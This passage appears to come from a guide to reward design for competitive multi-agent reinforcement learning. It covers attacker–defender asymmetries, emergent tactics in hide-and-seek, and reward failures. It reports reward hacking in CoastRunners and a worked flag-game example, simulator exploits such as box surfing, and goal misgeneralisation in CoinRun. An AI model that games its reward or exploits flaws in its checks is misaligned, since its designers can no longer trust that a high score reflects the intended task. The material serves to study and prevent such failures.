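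The attacker followed a script, so it didn't learn from those numbers and behaved the same way in every version. Its rewards changed only the defender's reward, adding a penalty when the attacker compromised a real machine and a bonus when it attacked a decoy. The "aggressive attacker" therefore behaved like the usual attacker, but with higher stakes for the defender.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested each of the nine combinations in 50 episodes. The table gives a number of steps for each combination, and in 95% of episodes the attacker took more steps than that before it first did damage. Higher numbers are better for the defender.

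| Defender's own reward | Expert attacker values | Stealthy values | Aggressive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert table | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Paid for decoys | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Small charge for decoys | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The paper recommends switching between defenders to suit the type of attacker, but all nine defenders faced the same scripted behaviour, so the attackers did not differ. The defender that scored 18 would be the natural choice against all three attackers. Even that is uncertain, because the worst 5% of 50 episodes is only two or three episodes, and each combination appears to have had a single training run.

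The defender's behaviour didn't change consistently between the aggressive and stealthy values. When rewarded for placing decoys, it spent 39.5% of its actions on them under the aggressive values and 35.1% under the stealthy ones. With a small penalty instead, it spent less on them under the aggressive values (22.4%) than under the stealthy ones (34.2%). The reward led the defender to place many decoys, but they didn't delay the attacker longest.

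In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) provide much stronger evidence about defenders. They trained 25 policies for each reward in each setting against a fixed attacker, and judged every policy by the number of compromised machines. The averages below cover all the network sizes they tested.

| Reward at each step | Average machines compromised |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
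| −1 if every machine is compromised | 10.29 |
| Both of the above | 2.00 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 6.29 |

As a defender improves, it learns less from a penalty for total defeat because total defeat becomes rarer. The defender can also lose 49 of 50 machines without being penalized. A reward for a clean network has neither problem, and even an untrained defender can receive it.

An attacker would probably earn a reward for total victory more often as it improved, so matching rewards for the same event can give the attacker useful feedback late in training and the defender useful feedback early. This is an inference, because the attacker in these experiments didn't learn.

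### When only one side learns

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) trained both sides with ML-Agents. The attacker uses energy to create enemy units, which move down a board of ten lanes toward four defenders. An episode ends when a unit gets past the defenders or a defender dies, so the attacker always wins eventually and the contest is over how long the defenders can last. Each defender gets −1 for losing, +0.001 for each step survived and +0.05 for destroying a unit. The attacker gets +1 for winning, −0.001 per step and −0.03 for trying to create a unit without enough energy.

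Hill describes the game as nearly zero-sum. The rewards for time and for the result have opposite signs for attackers and defenders, but defenders also get a bonus for destroying units, with no direct penalty for the attacker. Destroying one unit gives a defender as much reward as surviving 50 steps, and destroying 20 offsets the penalty for a defeat. Defenders therefore benefit from a steady supply of weak enemies.

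Hill trained the attackers and defenders together, and also trained each side alone against an opponent that acted at random. Each run lasted 500 episodes, and the average episode lengths below come from 100 runs.

| | Random attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random defenders | 19 steps | 14 steps |
| Trained defenders | 216 steps | 83 steps |

Against a random opponent, training made the defenders survive eleven times as long but let the attacker win only about a quarter sooner. The attacker had much less room to improve, because even a unit that moves five tiles per step, which seems to be the maximum, needs six steps to cross the board. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that defence was easier to learn.

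The tactics are more informative. When both sides learned, the attacker often sent units down both edges at once, or one behind another in the same lane. The defenders spread out to cover several lanes or gathered in one to concentrate their fire. Allowing for different episode lengths, the attacker used its two tactics about four times as often per step against learning defenders as against random ones. The defenders used theirs 50 to 70 times as often against a learning attacker as against a random one. This suggests that the opponent affects what defenders learn more than what attackers learn. The comparison is rough because Hill identified each tactic with a different simple rule about positions and timing.

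In *Autonomous Drone Combat*, Hansen, Louette and colleagues varied the opponents only for the defender. An attacking drone tries to reach a fixed target, and a defending drone tries to stop it by colliding with it. The defender gets 300 for an interception and −300 if the attacker reaches the target, and the attacker's reward has a similar form. Each drone also gets up to 1 per step for being close to what it is trying to reach, and small penalties for moving or spinning fast. With a discount factor of 0.99, the closeness reward adds up to at most 100 even if the flight never ends, so neither drone should gain more from hovering nearby than from winning.

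In the basic version, each drone learned against the other's current policy for a billion steps. In the other version, training ran in blocks of 10 million steps, and after each block the defender had a 20% chance of next facing a frozen attacker from earlier in training. The attacker never faced old defenders in either version.

Attackers had higher ratings than defenders. When the defender trained only against live opponents, its rating dipped slightly and then stayed flat. It did best against attackers from its own stage of training, which suggests that it was forgetting how to stop earlier ones. When it also trained against some past opponents, its final rating was about 1450 instead of about 1350, and it won more often against early attackers. Each version had its own pool of attackers, though, so the 100-point difference doesn't show how the two defenders would compare against the same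 opponents. Results also varied more when training included past opponents.

Hansen and colleagues attribute the attackers' lead partly to the task, since the target stays in place while the defender must keep adapting to a changing attacker. Their experiment shows that varied opponents can help a defender, but not whether they would help an attacker as much.

### Why the two sides differ

There are three main explanations for these gaps. Defence may be harder to learn because a defender must cover many threats. If that is the only cause, more training or better practice opponents should close the gap. The game itself may instead favour one side, and the gap should then remain however well both sides train. Or the designer may have adjusted the rewards until the sides looked balanced, in which case the balance should disappear when the designer removes the adjustment.

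Adjusted rewards are the easiest to identify because designers sometimes report them. *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (Deka and Sycara, 2020) introduced FortAttack, in which five guards protect a fort from five attackers and everyone can shoot. The guards win by killing all the attackers or keeping them out until time runs out. Each missed shot brings a penalty, which Deka and Sycara made larger for attackers because otherwise the attackers always won. They also argued that real attackers would avoid shooting because it would reveal them.

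With this adjustment, the lead alternated between the two sides. The guards first fired continuously in front of the fort, and the attackers learned to slip in from the side. After the guards spread out, most of the attackers drew fire on the right while one waited on the left for a chance to get in. The guards responded by covering a wider area. This alternation doesn't show that attack and defence were equally hard, because it depended on an unequal penalty. The result without that penalty, when the attackers always won, is more useful evidence, but it could mean either that the game favoured them or that guarding was harder to learn.

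*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, 2026) rewarded agents only for the result of the game, with no adjustments. Tablut is a board game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king and eight defenders try to get him to a corner. The agents learned by self-play combined with a search through possible moves. Until iteration 75 of 100, both sides won roughly 70–80% of their games against past versions. After that, the attackers' win rate climbed to 86% and the defenders' fell to 52%.

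Training used no shaping rewards, so they can't explain that gap. Lees and Matiisen say that the rules may favour the attackers or that defensive strategies may be harder to learn, but they did no separate analysis of the game's balance. The late change doesn't show which explanation is right, because an advantage in the rules may appear only once both sides play well. Both roles also shared most of one network, and the researchers reported forgetting between roles, so learning to attack better may have made the agents worse at defending.

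A game that favours one side can still produce equal results. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) describes a contest between two simulated carts, each balancing a pole, in which one player had only 30% of the other's maximum force. The researchers evened the contest by making the weaker player the "leader" in training, a role that improves a player's performance. Win rates after training therefore depend on both the game and how each side learned.

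MiniHedgemony helps to separate the two explanations. Attack improved almost twice as fast as defence, even though the defenders ended with higher ratings. An advantage for attackers in the rules would not easily explain this. The gap also does not seem to arise because defence started higher and had less left to learn. On the fitted lines, attack passed defence's starting level after about 305 million steps and kept improving at the same rate. This supports Wang and Soatto's view that defence was harder to learn because it depended more on the opponent's plans. However, this is only one game, and the defenders' high starting level may partly reflect the rule-based opponent they practised against.

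The drone and FortAttack studies also fit the idea that defenders must cover many threats. Training against past opponents made the drone defender forget less. In FortAttack, Deka and Sycara trained one guard policy against all the attacker strategies seen so far, and the policy's reward rose steadily instead of going up and down. But none of these studies tested the idea directly by varying the number of threats, for example by opening a second entrance to the fort.

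Attack was clearly the harder side to learn in one study. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Asymmetrical Multiplayer Game with Multi-Agent Asymmetric-Evolution Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for a Tom and Jerry video game in which four mice must complete tasks and one cat must stop them. The mice are the attackers by the definition used here. Early in training they won almost no games, because random play rarely completed a task and success required complex cooperation. As they got more practice than the cat, the cat's win rate fell rapidly. The final mice won 98.5% of 65 matches against top human players.

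The rules were the same throughout, so the cat's early lead doesn't show that the game favoured cats. The lead came at least partly from how hard it was for the mice to get started. Sun and colleagues designed the shaping rewards partly to keep the win rates close, and they gave the mice between 50% and 80% of the machines that played practice games, depending on recent results. The balance during training therefore doesn't show whether the game itself favours either side.

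The results don't support a general rule that attackers or defenders respond better to a given kind of reward. The differences seem to depend on how often an untrained agent gets useful feedback, how much teamwork it needs and how many kinds of opponent it must handle. Untrained defenders often get useful feedback more frequently than untrained attackers, but defenders often have to handle more kinds of opponent. Attackers can still have the harder job, as the mice did.

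If a goalkeeper keeps losing, a Unity developer can test whether it needs more practice before changing any rewards. A higher `team_change` value for the goalkeeper gives it more practice while the game and the win/loss reward stay the same. If it catches up, lack of practice was probably the problem. If it still loses after much longer training and against varied strikers, the cause is more likely to be the pitch or the rules, and a larger bonus for saves would only hide the problem.

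## Why do agents learn tactics that no reward mentions?

A reward for winning indirectly rewards every tactic that helps an agent win, and which tactics help depends on the opponent. When a striker learns to shoot low into the corner, the goalkeeper loses reward until it learns to stop those shots, and the striker then has to find another way to score. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls such a self-generated series of problems an autocurriculum.

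In their example, one player sits alone at a Go board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to line the edge with stones, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones in turn, the board and the aim stay the same, but the game is now Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

An agent in this position needs no bonus for trying new things. It seeks only more reward, and it tries unfamiliar tactics because its old ones stop working. But the players can cycle through the same tactics without improving, as in the penalty kick. Leibo and colleagues warn that this can happen even in richer games if agents forget how to beat old tactics.

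### Hide-and-seek

The best-known autocurriculum comes from OpenAI's hide-and-seek game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab and move objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

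An episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received any reward. At each later step, every hider got +1 if no seeker could see any hider and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. An agent that strayed too far outside an 18-metre square got −10. No reward term involved boxes, ramps or shelters.

The agents learned by self-play with PPO. Their tactics developed in six phases:

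| Episodes so far | New tactic | Why it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Seekers chase and hiders run | The reward depends on who can see whom |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together into a shelter | Seekers catch sight of hiders in the open |
| About 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | Chasing is useless against a locked shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | A shelter fails if the seekers have a ramp |
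| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter | The ramps are fixed, but some boxes are still loose |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build | Surfing requires a loose box |

For example, the hiders' shelters made ramps valuable to the seekers, although the reward function stayed the same. Early in training, a seeker that carries a ramp to a wall wastes its time, because the hiders are out in the open. Once the hiders sit in a locked shelter, the seekers get −1 at each of the 144 scored steps, or −144 in total before discounting. A seeker that uses a ramp to get in quickly could raise that total to nearly +144.

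Baker and colleagues found that agents needed 132.3 million episodes to reach the ramp defence, somewhat more than the rounded figures in the table. That is 31.7 billion steps of the game, which took 34 hours on a large distributed system. Unity's settings for Strikers Vs. Goalie stop training at 50 million steps, less than a six-hundredth as many. A Unity developer who sees no clever tactics after a normal run has therefore learned little about whether the reward could produce them.

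### Tactics that the physics allowed by accident

Box surfing surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected the ramp defence to be the last phase. It works because the simulation lets agents propel themselves even when they are not touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it can carry the box along. OpenAI said the six strategies included some "we did not know our environment supported".

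*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such stories, describes other exploits. The earliest version of the play area had no edges, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The designers then enclosed the area and added the penalty for leaving it. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to send it through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach.

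The reward encouraged agents to stay hidden or find the hiders, and all of these tactics helped them do so, though the designers hadn't meant to allow them. The designers added the −10 penalty in response to a tactic, so even this simple reward came partly from watching agents play.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues also tried replacing the hide-and-seek reward with a bonus for reaching situations the agents had rarely visited. When the bonus counted only the positions of the boxes, a lone agent moved around and shifted boxes a lot, but with no apparent purpose. When it also counted rotation and speed, or counted everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. With so many possible situations, an agent can probably find a new one without touching a box. Random network distillation, the other exploration bonus they tried, did slightly better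 than counting everything.

A designer who uses such a bonus must therefore decide in advance which parts of the game are interesting. Competition made that choice unnecessary because boxes and ramps mattered whenever they affected who could see whom.

The skills were still closely tied to hide-and-seek. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks, and the agents did slightly better than the alternatives on three of them. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch.

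### Sumo, penalties and a reward that fades

Untrained hiders and seekers constantly earn rewards by chance, but untrained wrestlers rarely do because they can't stand up. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, which used simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants". In their sumo game, an agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner got +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both got −1,000 for a draw. In kick-and-defend, a penalty shootout, the kicker got +1,000 for a goal and the defender got +1,000 for preventing one, while the losing side got −1,000.

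To get training started, they added an exploration reward $s_t$ for basics such as standing up and approaching the ball, and then withdrew it. The reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T]\,R,$$

where $R$ is the result of the match, $\mathbb{1}[t = T]$ is 1 at the last step and 0 before it, and $\alpha_t$ falls steadily to zero. The fade took 500 rounds of updates in sumo and 1,000 in kick-and-defend, typically 10–15% of the training. After that, only the result counted.

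Agents learned several tactics that had no reward term. The sumo humanoids developed a stable stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. In another run, one agent charged and the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right near the ball to mislead the defender. In a third game, a blocker learned to raise its arm and the runner learned to duck under it.

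Bansal and colleagues checked whether the exploration reward was responsible by training other agents with it throughout. These agents lost clearly to the agents whose exploration reward had faded. In sumo, they only stood and moved toward the centre of the ring. The defender stayed on its feet without defending, and the kicker carried the ball toward the goal instead of kicking it.

The size of the standing bonus helps explain this. A humanoid got 5 for each step it stayed upright, and the discount factor was 0.995. Ignoring smaller costs for effort and distance, standing forever would therefore be worth $5/(1-0.995) = 1{,}000$, as much as an immediate win. By contrast, the final sumo reward gave agents no reason to play safe, because a draw was as bad as a defeat. In MiniHedgemony, where extra penalties for bad outcomes encouraged caution, both sides often became passive.

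The comparison shows that keeping the exploration reward did harm. It doesn't rule out that the early phase affected the final tactics, because Bansal and colleagues didn't compare different starting rewards.

### Drones and pretrained players

These experiments don't show whether the tactics came from the opponent or from the simple reward, because most of the agents had both. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) separated the two in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*. They trained racing drones either alone or against a learning opponent, with either a dense reward for progress toward the next gate or a sparser reward for passing gates and finishing a lap first. With two drones, the dense reward also included a term for overtaking.

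The sparser reward and the opponent both mattered. The dense reward failed on tracks with obstacles, with or without an opponent, because a drone lost reward whenever it moved away from the next gate to get around an obstacle. With the sparser reward, a lone drone completed 98% of its runs on the easier obstacle track but none on the harder one. The drones that had both the sparser reward and an opponent did best, winning 91% of their simulated races on average.

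The drones also adapted to their rivals, although no reward term mentioned speed or blocking. Against an active opponent, a drone reached 9.9 metres per second and passed the last gate at 8.3. When the opponent had crashed, it reached only 8.7 and passed the last gate at 5.4, since it could collect the rewards safely. In one real-world race, the leading drone swung wide at a gate and forced the other into the frame.

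Pasumarti and colleagues call this a reward for winning, but it also rewarded passing gates and penalized crashing and turning fast. A drone got 50 for completing a lap first, 10 for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing one while behind. The gate rewards still guided the drone's route, so the result supports competition with a loose reward but doesn't show that a reward for winning alone would work.

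*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek without reinforcement learning. Its players were pretrained AI models that saw the game through a camera view and acted by writing short programs. They kept notes on what they had learned and revised them after each round of five games. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10.

The order matches the 2019 experiment, which suggests that it comes partly from the game, since a ramp is useful only once there is a wall to cross. But this is one recorded run, and the models' pretraining data already covered shelters and ramps and may have included accounts of the original experiment. *AgentGarten* acknowledges that the ten rounds therefore can't be compared with 100 million episodes to measure learning speed.

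### The same reward, different tactics

The reward is only one of the things that decide which tactics appear. In further tests, Baker and colleagues kept the hide-and-seek reward and changed the play area:

| Players per team | Boxes | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 4 |
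| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | None | 2 |

In the last case the hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields. They had the same reward as the hiders that built shelters, but with no walls to build against and no teammates to help, running was apparently good enough.

An agent's speed can also affect the tactics it learns. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) used Unity and ML-Agents to train a hider against a scripted seeker that moved at 1.5 units per second. A hider with a speed of 2 learned to turn and run, while one with a speed of 1 more often stayed where an obstacle was in view and neither player could see the other. The slower hider still escaped in only 1% of games.

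Observations also affect which tactics agents learn. Cohen attributes the roles in Unity's soccer game to players observing their teammates, but he didn't test this. Baker and colleagues tested the effect of what the value function observes. During training, their value function normally received the full state of the game, including objects hidden from the agent. When they limited it to what the agent could see, training never got past the third phase. Unity developers can expect this difficulty, because even MA-POCA's shared critic receives only its own group's observations.

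Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of opponents by changing only which past versions an agent practised against. Humanoid wrestlers that always faced the latest version won 25% of their games against the other groups, while those that faced random versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Ants did best when they faced versions from the whole of training, which raised their wins from 34% to 50%. A humanoid from early in training falls over by itself, so its opponent learns little from it, while an untrained ant is still hard to push out of a small ring.

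### How much does the exact reward matter?

If the walls, observations and opponents can change so much of what agents learn, the details of the reward might hardly matter. On this view, once competition drives learning, most of what agents do comes from the need to beat each other. Many different rewards would then lead to much the same skills, because a good tactic is useful for many aims. Hiders, for example, are better off when the seekers can't reach them, whatever their reward.

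The best evidence comes from a variant in which Baker and colleagues replaced the visibility reward with one based on food. The seekers gained 3 points for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost 3. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes.

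Baker and colleagues then varied a penalty of 1 that the hiders paid for going near the outer wall.

| When the penalty applied | Steps of experience until the trap appeared | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation time | 70 billion | The hiders got out before closing the trap |
| Always | 140 billion | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

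The hiders' main tactic in all three cases was to trap the seekers, although the penalty changed the details and made learning up to four times slower.

In other experiments, though, small reward terms changed how agents played. Chen and colleagues gave their hider 0.001 for each step it survived and −1 for being caught. In another version, they added 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and subtracted 0.001 for each step in view. A fast hider trained without the visibility term approached the seeker face to face and then backed off, while one trained with it followed the seeker from behind.

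This small term changed the hider's aim. Surviving in view earned $0.001 - 0.001 = 0$ per step, while surviving out of sight earned 0.002. Over a full game of 1,000 steps, the difference adds up to 2 before discounting, twice the penalty for being caught. At normal speed, the hider escaped in 19% of games with the term and 45% without it. However, the seeker followed a script, and Chen and colleagues seem to have trained each version once, so this is weak evidence about play between two learning agents.

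Other studies found the same kind of effect in self-play. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes fighters that trained against each other, with shaping rewards that made them aggressive, defensive or balanced. They won three of seven matches at a championship event, and the aggressive one beat every professional it faced. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), cars in the racing game Gran Turismo received a penalty for coming closer to an opponent than a set margin. They overtook assertively when the margin was small and drove cautiously when it was large.

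Simulated traffic gives similar results. *CounterPlay* (2026) describes an earlier system, Gigaflow, that gave each car its own reward weights during self-play, so that one policy could drive cautiously or assertively on demand. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies similarly and confirmed that varying the reward produced the intended range of driving styles. They also traced one failure to a missing incentive to stop at stop signs, which interaction with other drivers didn't make up for.

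Both sets of results make sense if a small term matters only when it is larger than the difference in results between two tactics. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, with no draws. Tactic A wins a share $p_A$ of games and tactic B a share $p_B$, and B also earns a style bonus that totals $b$ per game. Before discounting, B is the better choice when

$$b > 2(p_A - p_B).$$

If tactic A wins 55% of games and tactic B wins 50%, a total bonus of just over 0.10 for B is enough to favour it. If A wins 80%, the bonus must exceed 0.60. Trapping the seekers was presumably so effective that a penalty near the wall couldn't make another tactic better. Two ways of overtaking may win almost equally often, so a small reward term can determine which one the agent learns.

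Another variant by Baker and colleagues fits this account. They rewarded hiders for eating food while out of the seekers' sight. The food reappeared at random within a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the play area's, the hiders built a fort large enough to cover the square. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The food was equally valuable in both cases, but the larger square was harder to enclose.

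The formula treats the opponent as fixed, but a learning opponent can change the answer, as the goalkeeper did in the penalty-kick example. This explanation remains untested because none of these studies tested several sizes of a reward term against a learning opponent and measured both style of play and win rate.

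## How can a reward fail when both sides are learning?

The tactic that earns the most reward isn't always one the developer wanted. An agent may collect reward without trying to win, or two opponents may settle into behaviour that earns them both reward. Even when the reward is correct, the agent may learn to pursue a different goal. Developers need to distinguish these failures because a fix for one often doesn't fix the others.

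### Collecting reward instead of winning

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on that score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

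This is specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The lagoon was a flaw in the game from the start, but against a learning opponent, a reward can work well early in training and go wrong later.

Suppose an attacker must take a flag and carry it home. It gets 1 for bringing the flag home, which ends the round, and a bonus of $b$ each time it picks the flag up. The run home takes 40 steps and succeeds with probability $p$. If the defender catches the attacker on the way, the round ends and the attacker gets nothing more. The attacker can also stay where it is, drop the flag and pick it up again every ten steps. The defender loses reward only when the flag gets home, so it guards the route and leaves the attacker alone at the flag's stand. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two plans are worth

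$$\text{run home: } b + 0.99^{40}\,p \approx b + 0.67\,p, \qquad \text{keep picking up: } \frac{b}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 10.5\,b.$$

Running home is better only if the bonus $b$ is less than about $0.07p$, where $p$ is the chance that a run succeeds. With a bonus of 0.05, at least 71% of runs must succeed. An untrained defender stops few runs, so the attacker does best to run and the reward seems to work. Once the defender learns to stop three runs in ten, the attacker does better to stay by the flag forever, even though the reward hasn't changed. The defender then stops improving too, because the attacker no longer tries to run past it.

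The simplest remedy is to give the bonus only once per round. Picking the flag up again then earns nothing, so running home is better whenever it has any chance of success. A potential-based bonus also works, since the agent loses the bonus when it drops the flag.

OpenAI suggested other remedies in 2016. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since almost everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. In the flag game, though, ratings collected early in training would show nothing wrong, so someone would have to keep watching as the defender improved. OpenAI also suggested inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games, but warned that this inference could go wrong too.

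### Opponents who do better by not fighting

Two equal fighters, A and B, can each engage or avoid. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If both engage, each wins half the time, for an expected reward of 0. If only one engages, it strikes first and wins 60% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.2 and the other's is −0.2. If both avoid, time runs out and they draw. Each cell gives A's reward, then B's.

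| | B engages | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A engages | 0, 0 | 0.2, −0.2 |
| A avoids | −0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

A and B each get 0.2 more by engaging, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to engage. The developer then adds a penalty of 0.3 for engaging, perhaps to stop the fighters from swinging wildly.

| | B engages | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A engages | −0.3, −0.3 | −0.1, −0.2 |
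| A avoids | −0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

Each fighter now gets 0.1 more by avoiding, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to avoid. More training won't end the standoff, because avoiding is already each fighter's best choice under this reward.

Fighters stop engaging when the penalty exceeds the 0.2 they each gain by engaging. With a penalty of 0.1, both still engage and each gets −0.1, although both would get 0 if they avoided each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither fighter can gain by holding back alone. In a long match, however, fighters that observe each other might learn to hold back for as long as the other does.

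A penalty that is harmless to skilled agents can also stop untrained ones from learning to fight, just as a penalty for firing can keep an untrained shooter from practising its aim. A similar effect may explain why so many MiniHedgemony games timed out under the extra penalties, though Wang and Soatto didn't measure what each side would have gained by attacking.

A developer can therefore make the penalty for engaging smaller, or add it only after the agents have learned to fight. Penalising draws is less reliable. Suppose the penalty for engaging stays at 0.3 and both fighters lose 0.5 for a draw. Against an opponent who avoids, engaging is now better because it earns −0.1, while avoiding earns −0.5. But against an opponent who engages, avoiding is still better, earning −0.2 rather than −0.3. This ends the standoff but doesn't bring back the open fight, because at either equilibrium without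 random choices, one fighter chases and the other runs.

In a game with an attacker and a defender, the developer can count a timeout as a win for the defender. An attacker that never engages then always gets −1. If engaging carries a penalty of $c$ and the attacker wins with probability $p$, its expected reward is $2p - 1 - c$, so it should engage whenever $p$ is greater than $c/2$. With a penalty of 0.3, a 16% chance of winning is enough. An untrained attacker may have a lower chance than that, which is another reason to keep penalties low at first.

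### The right reward and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was worth 10 and everything else 0, so the reward matched the aim exactly. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

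The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The coin still had some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent missed it less often than one that couldn't see it would have.

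Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agent had learned instead. Its value function predicted a much higher return near the end wall than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. But when they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the area its value function rated highest. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the value function had learned to assign high value to being near the wall, although only the coin gave a reward.

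The CoastRunners boat scored highly on a bad reward, so correcting the reward would have helped. The CoinRun agent already had a good reward but scored poorly once the coin moved, and the remedy was to vary the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem, and more variation helped further.

Two per cent won't always be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed somewhere within a region in the top right corner of a maze. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

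Rewarding only wins doesn't prevent this failure either, because the agent can learn to pursue something that usually leads to a win. In another of their games, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of them were useless.

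Defenders can pick up similar habits. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. An agent gained 1 for each apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster, unless it was carrying a shield, which disappeared along with the monster. Collecting shields earned no reward. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even when that meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained in episodes of 200.

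An agent can also wrongly rely on the other players. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside a partner that always knew the order. They then gave it a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed this partner and kept collecting negative rewards, even though it could observe them.

Neither study trained two opponents against each other, so applying their findings to self-play is an inference. Self-play should prevent some of these habits. If a goalkeeper learns to guard only the right side because early strikers shoot there, later strikers can gain by shooting left. But opponents can't change the goals, the pitch or the length of the match. If these never vary, a striker could learn to run toward one end of the pitch instead of toward the goal, and no opponent would expose the mistake. The developer would have to move the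 goals in some training matches to reveal it.

### What a zero-sum reward prevents

If two players' rewards cancel at every step and both use the same discount factor, their returns also cancel, however they play:

$$G_1 + G_2 = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \,(r_{1,t} + r_{2,t}) = 0.$$

The two sides can't both profit from the same behaviour, unlike two fighters who each earn a bonus for landing a hit and lose nothing for being hit.

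Two fighters can still be passive when their rewards cancel. Suppose each fighter's 0.3 penalty for engaging goes to its opponent as a reward, so that the two rewards always sum to zero. Engaging an opponent who avoids earns $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, compared with 0 for avoiding. Against an opponent who engages, avoiding earns $-0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1$, compared with 0 for engaging. Both fighters still do best to avoid each other, because an attacker still loses 0.3 to gain 0.2.

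A zero-sum reward can also make the two sides compete over the wrong thing. If the defender in the flag game loses $b$ whenever the attacker picks up the flag, it has a reason to leave the route home and guard the stand. That would probably end the easy pickups. But if $b$ is large, the two sides compete mainly over picking up the flag, because getting it home is only a minor part of the score.

A zero-sum reward doesn't discourage exploits of the simulator, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek. It rewards a bug that hurts the opponent just like any other tactic, so the developer has to fix the bug in the physics or the rules. It also doesn't affect goal misgeneralisation, because that depends on what stays constant during training.

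A reward based only on winning and losing also leaves out everyone except the two players, so neither side has a reason to spare any bystanders who could get hurt. If the developer penalises the attacker for hurting a bystander and keeps the game zero-sum, the defender gains the same amount, so it has a reason to hide in the crowd. It is better to penalise each side for the harm it causes without rewarding the other. The game is then no longer zero-sum, but the common interest this creates is in keeping bystanders safe, which the developer wants.

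### Language models that play against themselves

Developers also use reinforcement learning, some of it competitive, to train large language models. The model is the policy, an action is a piece of text it produces, and the reward may come from the rules of a game, an automatic test or another model that grades the text.

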